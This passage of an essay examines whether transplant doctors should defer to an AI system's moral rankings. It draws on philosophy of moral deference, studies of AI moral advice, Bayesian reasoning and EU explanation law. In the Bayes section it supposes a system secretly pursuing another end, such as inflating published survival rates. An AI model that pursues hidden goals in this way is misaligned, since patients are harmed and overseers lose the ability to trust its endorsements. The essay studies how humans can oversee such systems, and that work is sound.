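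An AI that changes someone's mind has not necessarily misled them, since better arguments should persuade. But Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in 2025, found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In Khan's experiment, by contrast, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, presumably because each debater had an opponent ready to point out any falsehood. If the hospital's system writes a case for B, the doctors would be wise to have another system write the best case for A before they read either. The second system should preferably come from a different developer, because two copies of one model may overlook the same thing.

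### Where there is no answer key

When the debate about the 1,024 patients ended, the judge could open a file to see which debater was right. A debate about the liver might end with the statement "nine more years of life for B matter more than A's greater need". By then the debaters may agree about every fact, and no file will show which of them is right. The debate would still have been useful, because it would have reduced a long argument to one question in words the doctors understand, but they would have to answer that question themselves.

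It is also hard to find out whether debate improves moral judgment. As Henselmans and colleagues point out, researchers validate debate by checking whether judges reach the right answer, which requires the researchers to know that answer first.

Research proposals are an intermediate case, because a proposal may eventually succeed or fail, but only after a lot of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The test kept only strongly held judgments, which left 92 pairs. In August the best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal in 60 per cent of pairs, against an estimated 77 per cent for an experienced human. Tossing a coin for each pair would do at least as well as the model about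 4 per cent of the time.

Newer models have not done better. Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), the same month Lean users certified the Riemann proof. Astra scored below chance, and the other models scored near it.

TASTE grades models against researchers' preferences, so a model that could foresee which proposals would succeed might lose marks for disagreeing with the researchers, though nothing in the scores suggests that this happened. Baig and colleagues built the test because automating safety research would require models to do well at tasks that are hard to verify, including judging ideas. The scores are a reason not to assume that models can already do this.

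In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely cause is that developers can automatically mark millions of attempts at a proof or a program and train models on the results, but can't do the same for wise choices. The pattern has exceptions. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on choices at forks in long tasks and found that engineering was sometimes harder than research. The models averaged about 51 per cent on both kinds of research fork, but 58 per cent on one kind of engineering fork and 36 per cent on the other.

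If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the five-step argument has a serious problem. The best evidence that AI systems surpass people comes from tasks where people can check the answers and so do not have to defer blindly. The evidence is much weaker where nobody can check, as with the moral part of the liver decision.

### The liver verdict in parts

The doctors can check some parts of the ranking much better than others, so they do not have to accept or reject it as a whole.

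| Part of the verdict | Can the doctors check it? | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Survival estimates | Yes, against what happened to earlier patients | How long patients who never got a liver would have lived with one |
| Consistency with earlier rulings | Yes, by searching the records for similar cases | Whether the earlier rulings were fair |
| Logical validity | Yes, once someone has written out the premises | Whether the premises are true |
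| Weight given to age | Only whether it matches the hospital's policy | What the weight ought to be |

One can check the survival estimates against the outcomes of earlier patients. Suppose the system gave each of 200 patients a 70 per cent chance of living five years. If the estimates were accurate, about 140 should have lived that long. Luck alone would rarely take the number below 127 or above 153, so if only 115 survived, its estimates were too high.

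Logical validity is the easiest part of an argument to check, but it establishes the least. Take this argument: B would live longer with the liver than A would, the liver should go to whoever would live longer with it, and so it should go to B. The proof checker Lean could verify that the conclusion follows. It could also verify the same argument with "is richer" in place of "would live longer with it", because validity does not depend on whether the premises are right.

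Age is a difficult factor partly because it can count twice. Older patients tend to live less long after a transplant, so age already affects the survival estimate, and the hospital can check its records to see whether the estimate accounts for age correctly. Some people also believe that the young have a stronger claim because they have lived fewer years. Patient outcomes cannot confirm or refute this view, which is known as the fair innings argument.

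Suppose A is 61 and B is 34, and the hospital scores patients like this:

score = years gained + urgency points + w × (75 − age)

Here w is the weight given to youth. If A would gain 6 years and has 15 urgency points, A's score is 21 + 14w. If B would gain 15 years and has 3 urgency points, B's score is 18 + 41w. The scores are equal when 27w = 3, so w = 1/9. A gets the liver if w is less than 1/9, and B gets it if w is greater.

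A language model may contain no such formula, but the doctors could estimate its w by changing the ages in the file while holding the survival estimates fixed, and seeing when the ranking flips. They could then ask whether a year of youth should count for more or less than a ninth of a year of survival. They would have to ask a similar question about the urgency points, and they could not settle either question by calculation.

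## When to accept a verdict whose reasons cannot be followed

The doctors may be tempted to let the AI system decide how much urgency and youth should count. They would do so if they followed step 5 of the argument for deferring to it, which is that people should not overrule what they cannot judge.

*Moral deference* means accepting a moral verdict because of who or what gave it, without seeing why it is right. Philosophers debated it well before people could ask chatbots for moral advice. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Robert Howell imagined an app that correctly answers any moral question. People who are happy to let an app plan their route to work might still be uneasy about letting one decide whether they should keep a promise.

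### Understanding, calibration and risk

Alison Hills, the best-known critic of moral deference, gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but begins to wonder about it. A friend tells her that it is wrong. If the friend is reliable, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why. Hills treats moral understanding as the ability to explain in one's own words why an act is wrong and to work out what follows in a similar case. Eleanor could not say whether the same reasons apply to wearing leather. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) also discusses other possible objections to deference, including that testimony cannot pass on moral knowledge and that relying on it damages one's character.

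A surgeon who puts B first only because the system did is in Eleanor's position, and would have to ask it again when the next two patients arrive. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes a similar point from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, that helping people act as if they were more intelligent is easier for AI than truly improving their thinking.

The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that understanding is worth more than knowledge alone, but argues that deference may be less than ideal without being bad, and that nobody gains understanding by ignoring reliable advice. Howell similarly allows that deferring could almost always be the best choice, even if it would have been better to reach the same knowledge unaided. This seems right when someone else's life is at stake, since patients need a correct decision more than they need a doctor who understands the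 reasons for it. But doctors who defer to an AI system for years may lose the ability to notice when it goes wrong, and then their lack of understanding would harm patients too.

Sarah McGrath raises a different problem, which is how to identify a moral expert. Someone who knows nothing about meteorology can still check a weather forecaster by comparing the forecast with the next day's weather. People cannot check a moral adviser this way. They can compare the adviser's verdicts with their own moral judgements, but those are the judgements they hoped to improve.

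*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes a related puzzle. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, some people should know them better than others, just as with geography. Asking those people should then be no more suspicious than asking a geographer where Tartu is. Yet it does seem suspicious, which might suggest that there are no such truths. McGrath's point offers another explanation, since there could be moral experts whom nobody can reliably identify.

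An early medical program, MedEthEx, shows how this problem affects machines. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, a medical ethicist trained it by scoring possible responses to a case on four duties, such as respecting the patient's autonomy, and marking one response as right. The program then predicted what that ethicist would advise in new cases. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, as medical ethicists often do. Perfect accuracy would therefore have shown only that its answers matched its trainer's.

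Rodríguez-López and Rueda think moral experts are no more controversial than experts in economics, healthcare or fitness. The fitness example, if anything, supports McGrath, because a trainer's clients can find out whether they have become stronger.

In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people must, other things being equal, minimize their risk of doing wrong. If a source is more reliable than they are, insisting on their own judgement exposes others to extra risk, so deferring can be admirable, and even morally required. Suppose you have supported each of your country's wars when it began and later regretted your support, while a friend saw from the start that the war was unjust. Enoch thinks you should trust the friend about the next war.

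This example also partly answers McGrath, because you test the friend against your own later, calmer judgement. The hospital could similarly ask its doctors to review last year's disputed rankings, with no family waiting outside, and see whether they now agree with the system. But this review would find only mistakes the doctors can eventually recognise, and a system that shared their prejudices would do very well in it.

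If the doctors knew the system was more reliable than they are about the *moral* question, Enoch's argument would support something close to step 5. They are unlikely to know this, for the reasons McGrath gives.

### High ratings as credentials

People might take popular approval as the missing evidence of expertise. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt at a funeral. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair and an undergraduate had written the other, but participants did not know that a computer was involved.

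Participants rated GPT-4's passages as more virtuous, intelligent, fair and trustworthy, and agreed with them more. The preference was consistent but modest, typically 1.4 points on a scale that ran to 10 in each direction. When the researchers told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, 80 per cent identified it more than half the time.

The students were taking an introductory philosophy course, so even their best answers did not set a very high standard. In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues set a higher one by comparing GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Scientific American reported that 900 evaluators rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

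Both studies relied on ordinary members of the public, who might miss a subtle flaw. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) therefore included academics and clergy with experience in ethics. Participants overall chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 57 per cent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them made these comparisons, so the result could easily be chance.

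These ratings are good evidence that people find the models' moral advice helpful and well written, but much weaker evidence that the advice is right. The title of a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), suggests that part of the preference may come from style. People who rate moral advice, like those who write moral tests, also have only their own moral views to judge by.

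Trust also depends on whether people are told that advice comes from a human or an AI. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies with over 2,600 participants, who trusted human advisers more than AI ones even when both gave the same advice. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 73 per cent of people who had seen no advice said they would rather hear from a human expert. Among those who read both pieces of advice, 53 per cent preferred the human's when the sources were named, compared with 46 per cent when they were not.

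Advice can also influence people without good reasons behind it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) tested advice about sacrificing one life to save five, and found that it swayed people whether or not it came with an argument. So if the doctors come to agree with the system after reading its advice, their agreement is not an independent check on it.

### A good record without an explanation

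A stronger case for accepting unexplained verdicts comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody fully understands how lithium stabilises mood. But convincing theories have often led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that doctors should care more about whether a system has proved accurate than whether anyone can explain it.

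Juan Durán and Nico Formanek give this idea a general form in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can trust their eyesight, for example, without knowing how the retina works. Durán and Formanek's *computational reliabilism* applies this to computer simulations that nobody can follow from beginning to end. They list four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable, each of which has a counterpart in the hospital:

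- **Verification and validation.** Engineers check that the program computes what it should, and doctors compare its survival forecasts with what happened to patients.
- **Robustness.** The forecasts stay much the same when researchers use a different model or slightly different assumptions.
- **History.** Similar programs have succeeded or failed at similar tasks.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists who know the subject judge whether the design and the results make sense.

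Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the view to medical AI in 2021. They argued that a reliable result can justify a doctor's belief but is not enough to justify acting on it, because the doctor still has to work out what would be desirable.

An argument from a system's track record is weakest when the system is applied to a new kind of case. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients, which had learned that those with asthma were *less* likely to die. This was true in the records because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have ended the special care that made its predictions accurate. The researchers noticed the problem because a more readable model, trained on the same records, had learned the same rule. An explanation can therefore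 show where a system will stop being accurate, even if it adds nothing to the system's accuracy on familiar cases.

Lange gives four grounds for withholding or reconsidering deference to a system with a well-established advantage:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
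4. The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

If none of these applies, Lange says the user should defer. For an ordinary adult patient, the doctors may well have no grounds for rejecting the survival forecast, but nobody has validated the weight the system gives to urgency. Lange's fourth condition is hard to apply to an opaque system, because the doctors may not know which facts it used. They can sometimes find out by adding the missing fact to the file and running the system again.

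*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) gives a military example of how a good record can cover only a narrow part of a system's conduct. A targeting system might find and hit enemy vehicles very reliably without taking account of nearby civilians. A system that struck less reliably could be more ethical if it held back to spare those civilians.

New kinds of case are also harder to recognise in ethics than in medicine. Suppose the hospital's system has ranked hundreds of adults sensibly for liver transplants, and then has to rank a prisoner, or a patient whose drinking caused their liver disease. Their blood results may look ordinary. Whether they are new kinds of case depends on whether imprisonment or drinking should affect the ranking, which is part of the moral question.

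### The value of an endorsement

Suppose, though, that the hospital somehow knows how reliable the system's moral verdicts are. It endorses 90 per cent of right acts and 10 per cent of wrong ones. The doctors can then use Bayes' rule to work out how far an endorsement should change their minds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of endorsement if right ÷ chance of endorsement if wrong)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*, which here is 90 ÷ 10 = 9.

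Say the doctors lean towards A and think there is a 30 per cent chance that putting B first is right. In 1,000 cases like this, the act would be right in 300 and wrong in 700. The system would endorse 270 of the right acts and 70 of the wrong ones. An endorsed act would therefore be right in 270 of 340 cases, or about 79 per cent, so the doctors should change their minds if the system endorses putting B first.

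Now suppose the system endorses taking a healthy visitor's liver, which the doctors had given a 0.1 per cent chance of being right. In 10,000 such cases, the act would be right in 10. The system would endorse it in 9 of those and in 999 of the other 9,990. An endorsed act would therefore be right in 9 of 1,008 cases, or about 0.9 per cent, so the doctors should still refuse.

All this assumes that the system is trying to endorse right acts. Suppose there is an even chance that it is pursuing some other end, such as improving the hospital's published survival rate, and that it would then endorse half of right acts and half of wrong ones. Averaged over both possibilities, it would endorse 70 per cent of right acts and 30 per cent of wrong ones, and the likelihood ratio would fall to about 2.3.

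| Chance of being right before the endorsement | System aims at right acts | Even chance of another end | Certainly another end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

In the last column the ratio is one, so the endorsement is not evidence either way. If a system were more likely to endorse wrong acts than right ones, the ratio would be below one, and the system's endorsement would be evidence against the act.

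A shocking endorsement should also make the doctors trust the system less. If they had put the chance that it was pursuing a goal other than acting rightly at 10 per cent, they should raise that to about 36 per cent after it endorsed killing the visitor. A system with another goal would endorse such an act much more often than one that aimed to act rightly.

People have often been very sure of terrible moral views, so a 0.1 per cent estimate might only express prejudice. A ninefold increase is a good reason to look for arguments that the doctors have missed. Endorsements from two independent sources, each as reliable as the system, would raise the estimate from 0.1 per cent to 7.5 per cent, and three would raise it to 42 per cent. But AI models that learned from much the same text are unlikely to be independent.

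The 90 per cent figure is the least realistic part of the calculation. As McGrath's argument implies, the hospital could estimate it only from cases in which people already trust their own moral judgement. The system may do worse in the disputed or unfamiliar cases where the doctors most want its help.

### What patient A can demand

Even if B was the right choice, the hospital may still owe A an explanation. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases this right on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to look after their own interests when dealing with a powerful institution. This interest matters most when people cannot go elsewhere, and few patients can choose who allocates livers.

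An explanation helps people before and after a decision. If A knows that missed appointments count against patients, A can try to attend them all. If A learns afterwards that two missed appointments lowered the ranking, A can point out that a bus strike caused them. For this, A needs to know which rules the hospital applied, why it has those rules and how they led to this result.

Lazar makes a more political argument in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024). People with power over others must use it for good ends, follow proper procedures, and have the authority to use it. Members of the community must be able to tell whether these conditions hold, so Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations to the public as well as to the people directly affected. Rawls similarly demands that principles of justice be public. If the vendor's engineers set the weight given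 to youth, they have helped decide who lives without any patient or citizen giving them that authority, however good the survival rate is.

If an opaque system would save more patients than a simple points table that anyone can read, more patients would die if the hospital chose the table for its transparency, and A might well prefer the better odds. The hospital can avoid much of this conflict by using the opaque system only to forecast survival and putting that forecast into a published rule with fixed weights. It could then explain the rule in full and give A evidence of how accurate such forecasts have been.

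### The law in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Müller noted in 2020 that people disputed how far this right went and whether anyone could enforce it.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a customer's right to an explanation of an automated credit assessment (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused the customer a contract costing about €10 a month because the assessment was unfavourable. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce that result from their personal data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might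 be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing rights.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. It would not normally apply to the liver case if a surgeon really makes the decision. But in the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the same court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The right might therefore apply if a transplant team always followed the system's ranking.

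Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people demand a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a system on the Act's list of high-risk systems, and the decision seriously affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be fully automated. The list includes systems for emergency triage and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, but does not mention organ allocation by name.

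Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the rules that define and regulate the listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it may have little practical effect until those rules apply.

### Declining to act

A jury can acquit a defendant without believing that he is innocent, because it may only think the evidence was too weak to convict him. Similarly, the doctors can decline to follow the system's ranking without finding it wrong. They would need evidence against putting B first, such as a mixed-up scan, to find the ranking wrong, but to decline to act on it they may need only a reason such as that nobody has tested the system on patients like these, or that they could not justify the decision to A. Step 5 leaves out this difference because it is based on the assumption that anyone who overrules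 a verdict must be able to judge it.

People should sometimes decline to act on a verdict that is probably right. Suppose the system recommends switching off a patient's life support, and the doctors now think there is a 79 per cent chance that this is right. If wrongly switching it off would be nine times as bad as wrongly waiting, they should act only when the chance is above 90 per cent. They should therefore wait and look for more evidence.

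The liver case is harder because the organ cannot be stored for long. If the doctors refuse to give it to B, they are choosing A or someone else, and that choice needs a justification too. The hospital should therefore decide in advance what to do when the doctors do not accept a ranking, such as going back to its published allocation rule.

Many people already distinguish between listening to an AI system and letting it act. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) had 121 people choose among three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, and used a questionnaire about each person's values to infer which decision and which reasons those values favoured. Participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision, choosing it 40 per cent of the time. The questionnaire may sometimes have been wrong about which decision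 a person would really make, but sharing someone's conclusions was not enough to make an adviser popular. For new tasks, participants rejected all three advisers 12 per cent of the time if the adviser would only be consulted, and 38 per cent of the time if it would act on their behalf.

The option to decline is worth little if the doctors cannot use it in practice. Wood and Rebera warn that people who supervise a machine may understand it too poorly, have too little time or trust its output too readily to intervene. They also treat good judgement as a limited resource. A transplant team that had to examine every ranking in detail would soon approve them out of habit, so the hospital should save detailed review for unusual patients and close decisions. If the team then gives the liver to A, it can note in the file that nobody had tested how the system weighs urgency, and leave open whether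 B was the better choice.
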